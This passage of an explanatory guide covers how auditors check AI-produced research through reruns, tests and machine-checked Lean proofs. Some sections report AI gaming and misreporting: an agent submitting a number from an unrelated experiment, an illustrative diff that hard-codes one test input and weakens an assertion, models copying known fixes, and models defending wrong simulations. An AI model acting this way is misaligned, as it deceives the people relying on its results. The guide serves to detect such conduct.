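AI agents have quickly become good at the tedious work of rebuilding someone else's software environment. *CORE-Bench* (2024) introduced 270 tasks from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine, at three levels of difficulty. The best agent it tested scored 60% on the easiest level. By late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% on the hardest level using the coding tool Claude Code. The Princeton team that runs the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard then corrected some grading errors by hand and declared the benchmark solved.

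Nadgir and colleagues have since repaired the benchmark. They removed or edited the tasks with shortcuts and the 15 with errors, and added new ones, so it now has 39 tasks. The top agent gets all of them right, and the next four each get 97.4%. Scores still depend heavily on the tool around the model. GPT-5.4 scored 95% through Codex CLI but 51% through the benchmark's own tool, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% through that same tool.

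We can learn little from these scores about how often an agent would notice that a result does not reproduce, because CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code its builders had confirmed to work. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) calls this a major limitation and reports that, in some fields, more than half of published results fail to reproduce even with the original data and code.

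Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small experiment on 20 papers, not all of which were known to reproduce. The Institute for Replication had already assessed the ten social science papers, and the team deliberately included two that had fallen short of a perfect reproduction. The team did not know beforehand whether the ten machine-learning papers would reproduce. Five people each tried to reproduce ten results, half with an agent and half without. Working alone took them about twice as long, and they hit the three-hour limit in 5 of the 25 sessions without an agent. The agent needed no help after the initial set-up in 19 of its 25 sessions. At least one attempt matched the published figure for eight of the ten machine-learning papers, while one paper gave a different figure and one gave no result. All five participants were co-authors of the study, and it measured their speed, not whether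 they reached the right verdict.

An auditor who hands the rerun to an agent still has to read the agent's log. In one CORE-Bench task, GPT-5.4 found the data folder empty, searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from a different experiment. The agent's reported confidence doesn't help the auditor decide which runs to inspect. Across repeated runs, agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence was no higher on correct runs than on incorrect ones.

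### When the number matches and the description doesn't

Rerunning code doesn't test whether a report correctly describes how it got its numbers. One paper in Baumgärtner and Gurevych's collection describes a neural network that multiplies a signal by one learned number and adds another, but the code first squeezes both learned numbers into the range between 0 and 1. Rerunning the code reproduces the behaviour of the squeezed version every time, while anyone who builds the network from the paper gets a different network.

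The collection contains 92 real mismatches of this kind, mostly from AI research. The researchers gathered them from complaints on the code-sharing site GitHub and from published attempts at reproduction. They then gave 22 models the papers and the code and asked them to list the mismatches. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7%. Models had the most trouble with steps that are in the code but not in the paper, probably because there is nothing in the text to compare them with.

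Recall also fell as the papers and code got longer, and most models did worst on the newest papers, which they were least likely to have seen in training. Both are problems for auditors, whose material is usually new and often long. Stronger models released since then may well do better.

Most of the mismatches the models reported were correct. The researchers assembled a fuller list of 129 mismatches for 20 papers. GPT-5 found 51% of them, and 88% of its reports were correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 41%, and 95% of its reports were correct. An auditor can therefore treat each reported mismatch as a good lead, but an empty list is weak evidence that the description is accurate. The collection excludes ordinary bugs by definition, so these figures don't measure how well models find them.

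A successful rerun proves that the code and data produce the reported number, to within the tolerance. It rules out a figure that somebody mistyped or invented after the run, unless that figure happens to fall within the tolerance. It can't reveal an error in the code or data that carries through to the number. If the print shop's script counts cancelled orders, the log, the results file and the report will all give 231.04 or its rounded form, and so will every rerun.

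## Testing whether the code does what was asked

Re-execution runs the code on the inputs it came with, while testing runs it on other inputs for which the auditor knows the correct output, or at least something that must be true of it. Code from an AI system often comes with passing tests, but the auditor still has to add more because the supplied tests may contain the same mistakes as the code.

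### A bug that the supplied tests miss

Suppose the print shop asked for its average order, excluding cancelled orders, and the model wrote this function and two tests. Each order is an amount in euros and a status. `assert` stops the program if the condition after it is false.

```
def average_order(orders):
    total = 0
    for amount, status in orders:
        if status != "cancelled":
            total += amount
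    return total / len(orders)

assert average_order([(200, "paid"), (300, "paid")]) == 250
assert average_order([(80, "paid")]) == 80
```

The function leaves cancelled orders out of the total, but `len(orders)` still counts them, so any cancellation makes the average too low. Both tests pass because neither includes a cancelled order.

This mistake could undermine the shop's main finding. The script's averages rose 8.0%, from 213.87 euros in 2024 to 231.04 in 2025. If customers cancelled 10% of orders in 2024 and 4% in 2025, the true averages are 237.63 and 240.67, a rise of 1.3%. Most of the reported increase would come from the drop in cancellations.

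### Tests the auditor can add

A held-back test is a test the code's author hasn't seen. The auditor writes it from the specification, preferably before reading the code, and works out the expected answer by hand. For two paid orders of 200 and 300 euros and a cancelled one of 400, the average should be 250, but the function returns 166.67. Dong had Claude Haiku 4.5 write two solutions to each of 540 short programming problems and showed it some of the tests. Of the 1,080 solutions, 110 passed the visible tests but failed the held-back ones.

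A limiting case is an extreme or very simple input with a known answer. If customers cancelled every order but one, the average must equal the value of the remaining order. If they cancelled every order, there is no average, but the function returns 0, which someone could mistake for a real figure. The shop's request doesn't cover that case, so the auditor has to ask the shop what the function should do. In science, the known answer can come from theory or measurement. One problem in SciCode, the collection of research programming problems, simulates a helium atom by random sampling, and its original test depended on one particular sequence of random numbers. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) replaced that test with a check that the mean energy is within 0.05 hartree (a unit of energy) of helium's lowest possible value.

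For a property test, the auditor needs only a rule that must hold for every input. Adding a cancelled order must not change the average, and the average must lie between the smallest and largest orders that count. A program can try both rules on thousands of random lists. The function breaks the first rule on any list with a paid order, but it breaks the second only on some lists. For example, paid orders of 100 and 300 with one cancellation give 133, which is wrong but within the range. In SciCode, the reference solution to a problem about rotations had a sign error. Hu and colleagues found that its matrix was not unitary, so it could change the length of a vector, which a rotation never does. Testing whether the matrix was unitary would have exposed the error even if no one knew the correct matrix.

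The auditor can also calculate the same quantity another way, here with a spreadsheet's AVERAGEIF function, and compare the two results on the real data. If they differ, one of them is wrong or the specification has two readings. Agreement is weaker evidence if the same model wrote both versions, since it may have made the same mistake twice.

In mutation testing, the auditor checks the tests by making small changes to the code and seeing whether any test fails. If we delete the line that skips cancelled orders, both supplied tests still pass, so neither checks that cancelled orders are skipped. Some changes, such as starting the total at `0.0`, don't affect the results, so a change that no test catches is only a reason to look closer. Hu and colleagues found a gap of this kind in a SciCode test. The test required six steps of a matrix calculation, but the input was so symmetrical that the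 calculation had to break down before the end, so the test could not check the later steps.

These tests cover only the inputs somebody tries, whereas a formal proof that a program meets its specification can cover every input.

### Simulations that solve the wrong equation

Limiting cases and property tests matter most in simulation, where nobody knows the right output in advance. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026), Song, Liu and colleagues studied input files for MOOSE, a widely used program that simulates physical processes such as heat and flow. They wrote 220 requests, each with an expert's reference file, and gave the requests to several models.

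Each block in a MOOSE file adds a particular term to the equation or sets a condition at the boundary. A program can therefore read the file, work out the equation it encodes and compare that with the intended one. The score is 1 minus the weighted share of items that don't match, with errors in the structure of the equation weighted most heavily. In the main test, a model had one round to repair its file using error messages. For each of the three main models, 39% to 40% of all 220 files then ran but scored below 0.85. When the models received a list of mismatched terms instead, this share fell to between 28% and 31%. The study counts a file as running if the solver starts before any error appears, so some of these runs may have failed later.

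Repairs can cause the problem. A model that sees an error about an undefined property may delete the block that mentions the property. In one example, the deleted block described change over time. Without it, the file ran but solved for a steady state instead of following the process.

Song and colleagues also made 30 pairs of simulations, each with one correct version and one containing a deliberate error. All of them converged, meaning that the solver settled on an answer, so checking only for a successful run would have caught none of the errors. Their own score detected the structural errors, but a wrong coefficient could noticeably change the result while leaving the score close to 1. An auditor therefore has to check the coefficients as well as the terms.

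Comparing outputs with stored values can also miss errors. In one case in *Solver to System* (2026), an agent using Gemini 3.7 approved a program for the wave equation because the saved values matched the expected ones within tolerance, even though the program contained an extra force that violated conservation laws. Testing directly whether the conserved quantity stayed constant would have been a better check.

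Asking the model whether the physics is right doesn't help much. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes simulations in which a substance seems to run out because the code fails to conserve it as it moves. It also reports that models defended wrong results with sophisticated, consistent arguments and responded to further prompting with more justification instead of a correction.

### When the code and the tests share a misreading

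Tests depend on how their author interpreted the task. If the model mistakenly counts cancelled orders towards the average, it may also write a test that expects 300 euros where the shop expects 250, and the code will pass. More tests from the same model will probably repeat the mistake.

One common remedy is to have a model write several programs for the same request. If the programs behave differently, the request is probably ambiguous. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested whether ambiguous requests in turn lead to programs that behave differently. One of their examples asks for the largest value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Every program Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote returned the largest number, but the tests required the largest whole number.

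The researchers took tasks from MBPP and HumanEval, which contain short Python problems, and LiveCodeBench, which contains harder competition problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers ran them all on the collection's own test inputs. They then counted the tasks for which all ten of a model's programs behaved alike and were wrong. This happened on at least 3% of HumanEval tasks, at least 10% of MBPP tasks and 18% to 32% of LiveCodeBench tasks. The rate was 23% to 55%, up to 5.5 times the original, on versions of the MBPP tasks whose descriptions other researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory.

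The rate on LiveCodeBench partly reflects how hard the problems are, and vaguer descriptions hardly changed it. In the ambiguous versions, a program marked wrong may follow a reasonable reading of the description that differs from the original author's. An auditor has the same problem, though, since the client also has one reading in mind.

Ten matching programs rule out only those other readings of the request that the model would produce at least about a quarter of the time. If the model would produce a different reading with probability *q* on each attempt, the chance that *n* attempts all miss it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which is about 5% for ten attempts when *q* is 26%. Ruling out a 1% reading with the same confidence takes about 300 matching programs, and even these would not show that the reading they share is the right one.

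Asking clarifying questions helps, but only if someone notices that the request is ambiguous. In a simulation by Richter and Papadakis, GPT-4.1-mini generated a question whenever its programs differed, and a second model, given the intended behaviour, generated the answer. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate rose from 36% to 51%, compared with 76% with the original descriptions. On 23% of the tasks, all its first programs were wrong in the same way, so it generated no question.

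Many of Dong's 110 failures also seem to come from unclear task descriptions. The 110 include 11 of the 12 MBPP tasks that Richter and Papadakis name as ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. AI code reviewers from three model families all missed the same 57 failures. Two models later judged that in 44 of these, the description did not settle what the hidden test expected.

The auditor should ask the client for a few worked examples, including awkward ones such as a refunded order or one with no items. Richter and Papadakis found that vague descriptions did much less harm in HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, whose tasks include sample inputs and outputs.

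### How often published tests are wrong

Professional developers also write faulty tests. The best evidence comes from audits of benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks for comparing models. In SWE-bench, a model has to fix real problems that users reported in open-source Python projects. Each fix is graded with the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own solution. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 of these tasks, in 2024 after having three experts check each candidate task.

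OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second check, published in February. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that the o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name not given in the task, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One task's tests cover three faults, but its description includes only one of them, in a mathematical function.

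The 59.4% figure applies to tasks that a strong model often failed, where faulty tasks are probably more common. About 82 tasks in the sample were faulty, so at least 16% of the full 500 are. The sample is also poorly suited to finding tests that are too easy, because a model would usually pass those.

OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing its 731 public tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task, and the count was 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Neither review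 covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

Most of the faults cause good code to be rejected, but weak tests are more dangerous for an auditor because they let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. This was the largest gap between the two reviews for any fault, so AI reviewers may easily overlook weak tests.

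OpenAI ran both audits itself, on benchmarks used to score its own models. Hu and colleagues, a group of physicists and engineers, found even more faults in SciCode. They reviewed all 65 problems used for scoring, not just the ones models failed. They re-derived the target answers, and each fault they found was then challenged in a second pass. Of the resulting 263 defects, 192 cause a test to reject correct code, and only eight make a test too lenient. Recognising 150 of the 192 takes specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics. The most common scientific fault was a test that enforced a convention the task had not specified. Some tests also required a relative accuracy of 10⁻¹⁵, so strict that rounding alone could make a correct program fail.

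Hu and colleagues dropped one problem that had no unique answer, corrected the rest and retested twelve models. The models solved 45% to 60% of the individual steps on the original benchmark and 84% to 98% on the corrected version. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 58.2% to 98.3%. Hu and colleagues did all the reviewing themselves, so no one independent has confirmed the corrections, but they published a record of each change.

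When a test fails, the auditor should check the test before concluding that the code is wrong, starting with whether the specification requires what the test checks.

### Code that passes by exploiting the test

A model that can see or edit the tests can make them pass without doing the task. This often shows up in a diff, which marks the lines removed from a file with a minus sign and the lines added with a plus sign. Suppose the auditor gives the model two failing tests and asks it to fix the shop's function. The revised files might contain these changes:

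```
 def average_order(orders):
+    if orders == [(200, "paid"), (300, "paid"), (400, "cancelled")]:
+        return 250
     total = 0

-assert average_order([(80, "paid"), (50, "cancelled")]) == 80
+assert average_order([(80, "paid"), (50, "cancelled")]) > 0
```

The first change returns the expected answer for one exact list but leaves the bug in place. The second weakens a test so that the function's wrong answer, 40, passes. Dong's system checks a model's revisions for similar signs: a deleted assertion, a skipped test, or a new catch-all handler (code that intercepts any error and carries on). Such edits can be legitimate, since tests are often wrong, but each one needs a reason. The auditor should restore the original test files, using the recorded hashes, and rerun the tests with slightly different numbers. Changing the cancelled order from 400 to 500 euros is enough to expose the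 first change.

The auditor can also make the request and the tests conflict to see which one the model follows. *When Specifications Conflict* (2026) pairs written requirements with visible tests that call for different behaviour, then runs the model's code against a separate check for each. The procedure produced 67 usable conflicts from 200 MBPP tasks.

A model can pass the tests by reproducing a known solution, which leaves nothing suspicious in the diff. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the audit judged almost impossible. The tests for one task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning trace, the model wrote that Django, the software it was fixing, had added this parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the model had seen the solution in training. The Decoder's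 *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

A copied fix may be good code, but it is poor evidence of how the model will do on a new problem. An auditor who has the run log and the trace may find signs of copying in them.

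### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

The maintainers of an open-source project decide whether to merge a patch, which means adding a proposed change to the main code. Their standard is closer than a set of tests to checking whether the code does what was asked. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on real issues in open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of them (±19 percentage points). METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and judged that none could be merged without changes.

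METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a larger experiment with actual maintainers. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models without being told who or what had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. To account for these rejections, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. The adjusted acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the rate at which patches passed the tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass.

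The maintainers' reasons included poor style, damage to other parts of the code and failure to solve the reported problem. Style matters less in a script that someone will use once, but the other two are faults in any code, and the tests missed them. The study probably understates how well models would do in practice, because the models had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. But METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, though they would normally expect a patch to include them.

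## Checking a formal proof by machine

A program can check a formal proof step by step, even one too long for anyone to read. An auditor still has to judge whether the statement the proof establishes is the one people have in mind.

### How Lean works

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. Here is the print shop's pricing rule in cents, followed by a theorem that a larger order never costs less than a smaller one:

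```
def price (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  4500 + 12 * min n 1000 + 8 * (n - 1000)

theorem price_mono (a b : Nat) (h : a ≤ b) :
    price a ≤ price b := by
  unfold price
  omega
```

`Nat` means the whole numbers from zero up. Subtraction on these numbers stops at zero, so `n - 1000` adds nothing to the price of a small order. The theorem's statement is everything between its name and the second `:=`, and it means that for any whole numbers *a* and *b* with *a* ≤ *b*, the price of *a* leaflets is at most the price of *b* leaflets. The proof comes after `by`. `unfold price` replaces `price` with its definition, and `omega` is a ready-made procedure for simple arithmetic.

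`omega` is a complicated program and may contain mistakes, but Lean doesn't accept its results without checking them. `omega` has to produce a full proof in a basic language with a fixed set of rules, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, argue that this design suits AI because the kernel can check proofs from an untrusted source. The check doesn't depend on how the model found the proof or what its reasoning trace contains.

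A proof also rests on axioms, which are statements that the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones, and mathematicians use all of them freely. `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. `Classical.choice` picks an object from any collection that isn't empty. `Quot.sound` makes objects equal when a user has defined them as equivalent, like the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. Anyone can add more axioms, including false ones.

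A model that can't finish a proof can write `sorry` in place of the missing part. Lean prints a warning but lets later theorems build on the result. The command `#print axioms price_mono` lists every axiom that `price_mono` depends on, directly or through other theorems, and a missing proof appears in the list as `sorryAx`.

### A wrong definition that still passes

Suppose the model had translated the shop's rule like this:

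```
def price (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  4500 + 12 * 1000 + 8 * (n - 1000)
```

This definition charges every customer for at least 1,000 leaflets at the higher price, so an order of 900 costs 165 euros instead of 153. The theorem is still true, Lean accepts the same proof unchanged, and the list of axioms contains nothing unusual. The kernel can't compare the definition with the shop's price list.

An auditor can catch this mistake by trying the definition on a case with a known answer. The command `#eval price 900` prints 16500. Many definitions in mathematics describe objects that no computer can calculate, so the auditor has to prove small facts about them instead. For `price`, one such fact would be that `price 0` equals the set-up fee, which is false under the wrong definition.

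The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who believe they have proved something, warns that it is easy to write a complicated statement, call it `TheRiemannHypothesis` and prove it, even though it isn't the Riemann Hypothesis. Someone can even redefine the whole numbers so that a trivial statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

Mistakes of this kind can also affect a whole library. According to *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), Meta announced in spring 2026 that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy, in a discussion among Lean users, couldn't find one of those formalised statements without a fatal error. The project had mostly used other AI models to check whether its translations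 were faithful. McCarthy's verdict covers only one book, so it doesn't give an error rate for the other 25.

### Four criteria, applied to the Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the conjecture that every zero of the zeta function has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The function's zeros are closely linked to how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with Claude. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional paper.

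A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics that most Lean projects build on. The communities used four criteria from a post that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published on 12 November:

1. The formal statement is correct.
2. The code compiles without errors.
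3. The code proves exactly that statement.
4. Independent checkers accept the proof.

The correctness of the statement was the easiest part to establish, because the statement was written before the proof and so could not have been adjusted to fit it. Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann Hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes this definition and the formal theory of the zeta function behind it. For a new theorem, the auditor has to find someone who knows both Lean and the subject to check the statement.

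Dozens of people then compiled the code and got the same export file, which contains the whole proof in the kernel's basic language. A build can succeed without checking the main theorem if it leaves out the file that contains it, so the checklist includes a step to confirm that the file is in the build. The checklist also calls for a complete project that fixes the versions of Lean and Mathlib, since both change so often that a standalone file may not compile a few months later.

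To check that the code proves exactly the right statement, volunteers stated the Riemann Hypothesis in a separate file that imports only Mathlib. Two tools, `comparator` and `con-leche`, compared this statement with the theorem in Alpöge's library and found them identical. This comparison addresses the risk that a familiar symbol was redefined somewhere in the 17 million lines of code.

Finally, Lean's own kernel accepted the exported proof, and so did checkers that other people had written in different programming languages, so a shared bug is unlikely. Two of the checkers, `con-leche` and `con-ron`, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is sound. The export is inert data, so any malicious code hidden in the Lean files couldn't interfere with these checks.

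Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a detailed record of his verification. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), he compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the five main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* gives running times of under 28 minutes for the checker nanoda and a little over three minutes for `con-leche`. Another checker, lean4lean, stopped at a preset limit on five files but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. An outsider can therefore repeat this part of the audit in an afternoon, not counting the time needed to compile the code.

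An auditor should always print the list of axioms a proof uses, although it isn't one of the four criteria. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents an invalid proof, a few lines long, that Lean 4.33.1 appeared to accept. The security company had found a bug in the function that extracts part of a text. When the part was at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole text. The "proof" evaluated the same expression both ways and concluded that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel wasn't at fault. The proof used `native_decide`, a command that trusts the result of compiled code, and this appeared in the list as a fourth axiom. Lean's developers finished repairing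 the function five days after the report.

The evidence that Mathlib's statement is true is about as strong as such evidence gets, but it covers only the five statements the checkers compared. The proof also settles a generalised Riemann Hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function, but not for the much wider class of functions that some versions of the conjecture include. An auditor who reads "generalised Riemann Hypothesis proved" in a press report has to look up which version Alpöge proved.

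Nobody yet understands the whole argument. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge's note, in which he admits to presenting it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing isn't a verdict on the proof.

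### What one verified theorem covers

Anthropic had used the same kind of audit for Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team of Claude agents wrote about 13 million lines of Lean in eleven days in August 2026. People wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem. It is unusually easy to judge because it involves just whole numbers and powers: if *n* is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ.

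Buzzard, who had a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, checked for cheating. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he compiled the code and ran the standard checking tool. He then had an AI agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, since such lines could change how Lean reads the rest. He read the list of about 100 lines and found that they only defined a convenient shortcut. This is a good way to make a huge file manageable, but it relies on the agent to list every such line.

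The 29,511 theorems in the proof include famous ones, such as Mazur's theorem and Ribet's theorem, but Claude proved only the special cases used in the argument. This doesn't affect the kernel's check of the main theorem. But a mathematician who wants to use Mazur's theorem elsewhere has to read the formal statement first to see which cases it covers.

### When the paper and the Lean code differ

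OpenAI published both a paper and Lean code when it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and OpenAI's model had found a case in which a solution breaks down after a finite time. Mathematicians interviewed by NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* found the 166-page paper almost unreadable but believed the result because the code compiled. The compiled code is a reasonable basis for believing the theorem, but Bastounis and colleagues argue that it is no basis for believing the paper.

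They begin with the claim that the polynomial *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. This is true because *p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that used (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model instead wrote a proof with the correct factors. Lean accepted it, which verified the theorem but left the error in the user's written proof.

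In OpenAI's paper, one mismatch concerns Lemma 8.6. The lemma deals with functions of two variables, *y*₁ and *y*₂, that repeat with period 1 in each. Given such a function *F* with average zero, it solves the equation

(√2 − 1) ∂φ/∂*y*₁ + ∂φ/∂*y*₂ = *F*

for φ and limits how large φ and its first *m* derivatives can be. In the paper, the limit depends on the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*. In the Lean code, it depends on the first *m* + 5.

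The extra derivative comes from an infinite sum. We can write *F* as a sum of waves, each with a pair of whole numbers *k* as its frequency. Solving the equation means dividing each wave by a number that may be as small as a constant over 1 + |*k*|, which can enlarge the wave by a factor of about 1 + |*k*|. Taking *m* derivatives enlarges it by up to about (1 + |*k*|)ᵐ. On the other hand, if the first *m* + *r* derivatives of *F* are bounded, its waves shrink at least as fast as (1 + |*k*|)^−(*m*+*r*). Multiplying the three factors shows that each wave contributes at most a constant times

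(1 + |*k*|)^(1−*r*)

In two dimensions, the sum over all *k* is finite if the exponent is below −2. The paper uses *r* = 4, which gives an exponent of −3, while the Lean code uses *r* = 5, which gives −4. Both sums are finite, so this step looks sound in both versions. But the paper's claim is stronger because it assumes less about *F*, and the cited Lean theorems prove only the weaker claim.

The theorem can still hold because the Lean code is a separate, complete argument whose later steps use the weaker estimate. The paper's argument depends on the stronger estimate, which the kernel hasn't checked.

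Another, more fundamental mismatch is in a step towards showing that two solutions must coincide. The paper bounds a pressure term using only the size of the difference between the solutions' velocities, while the bound in the Lean code also depends on how quickly that difference varies in space. The paper relies on a published theorem, and the Lean proof uses a different argument instead. The two bounds are hard to compare, and the Lean version can't simply replace the paper's.

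Bastounis and colleagues trace mismatches between written arguments and formal proofs to the way AI systems produce the formal proofs. The system revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, and the kernel accepts any valid proof of the theorem, whether or not it follows the written argument. If the written argument contains an error, the system has to depart from it to succeed.

They take no position on whether OpenAI's paper is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI replies that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, the written one needs the same review as any other paper. OpenAI describes the code as a formalisation of the paper's results, which may be true of the main theorem but isn't true of every lemma.

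An auditor with the same task can copy part of their method. They asked GPT-6 Astra to compare a lemma with the Lean code, and in about three minutes it named the files and lines where the two differed. They found it slow and delicate to confirm such differences by hand. The comparison would be much easier if a paper listed the Lean theorem for each of its lemmas.

### What the undecidability result implies

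Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI can guarantee faithful translation in general. They imagine a textbook with a numbered list of polynomials. For polynomial number *e*, the author defines *n*ₑ as the smallest *n* for which

*p*ₑ(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0

has no solution in whole numbers from zero up. The author then sets *r*ₑ = 1/(*n*ₑ + 1) and remarks that (*r*ₑ + 1)² = *r*ₑ² + 2*r*ₑ + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark has a meaning only if *n*ₑ exists. If the equation has a solution for every *n*, there is no such number and nothing to translate.

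When the equation has at least nine unknowns *x*, no program can decide for every *e* whether *n*ₑ exists. The argument builds on the result that settled Hilbert's tenth problem, that no program can tell whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Deciding whether any *n* makes the equation unsolvable is harder still, and would remain impossible even with a device that solved the halting problem by telling whether an arbitrary program ever stops.

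Lean doesn't prevent a mistranslation here. For the polynomial *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*, the equation has the solution *x*₁ = *n*, *x*₂ = 0 for every *n*, so *n*ₑ doesn't exist. Lean's `sInf` function returns the smallest element of a set of whole numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. A translator that uses it gets *n*ₑ = 0 and *r*ₑ = 1, and Lean accepts the remark about a number that the textbook doesn't define.

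The result rules out a translator that always gives an answer and handles every possible text correctly. It doesn't show that any particular translation is wrong or impossible to check. A translator may decline, or ask the author to prove that *n*ₑ exists. The limit applies to every mechanical procedure, not just to language models. It has little to do with the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof, which a trained reader can see by comparing the formulas. For the Riemann Hypothesis, people had to judge one definition and the few it builds on.

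The example is still useful to an auditor because default values are common in Lean. Division by zero gives 0, just as subtraction in the shop's pricing rule stops at 0. When a formal statement uses such an operation, the auditor should check that inputs for which it has no proper meaning can't arise or are excluded by the statement.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many of the manuscripts do not include a machine-checked proof.

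OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a wrong sign had invalidated the central argument of one, and the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims, clarifying assumptions and updating a citation. The 17 manuscripts make up about 2.4% of the collection, but this is not an estimate of the error rate, because nobody could have checked the rest in a day and some of the revisions may have been minor.

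Accounts differ on who found the mistakes. OpenAI says an internal audit found them, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. A later Infobae article cites a Scientific American report that outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals.

About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation, according to the repository. A company representative said about 50% of results were published without full verification, though that figure may measure something slightly different. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results without Lean proofs. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and one had a formal proof.

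The auditor therefore has to check whether each manuscript has a Lean proof. If it does, the four criteria apply to its main theorem, but its prose remains unverified for the same reasons as in the Navier–Stokes case. If it doesn't, the auditor should also find out which other manuscripts it depends on, because the wrong sign affected three papers.

### A verified theorem that may not answer the question

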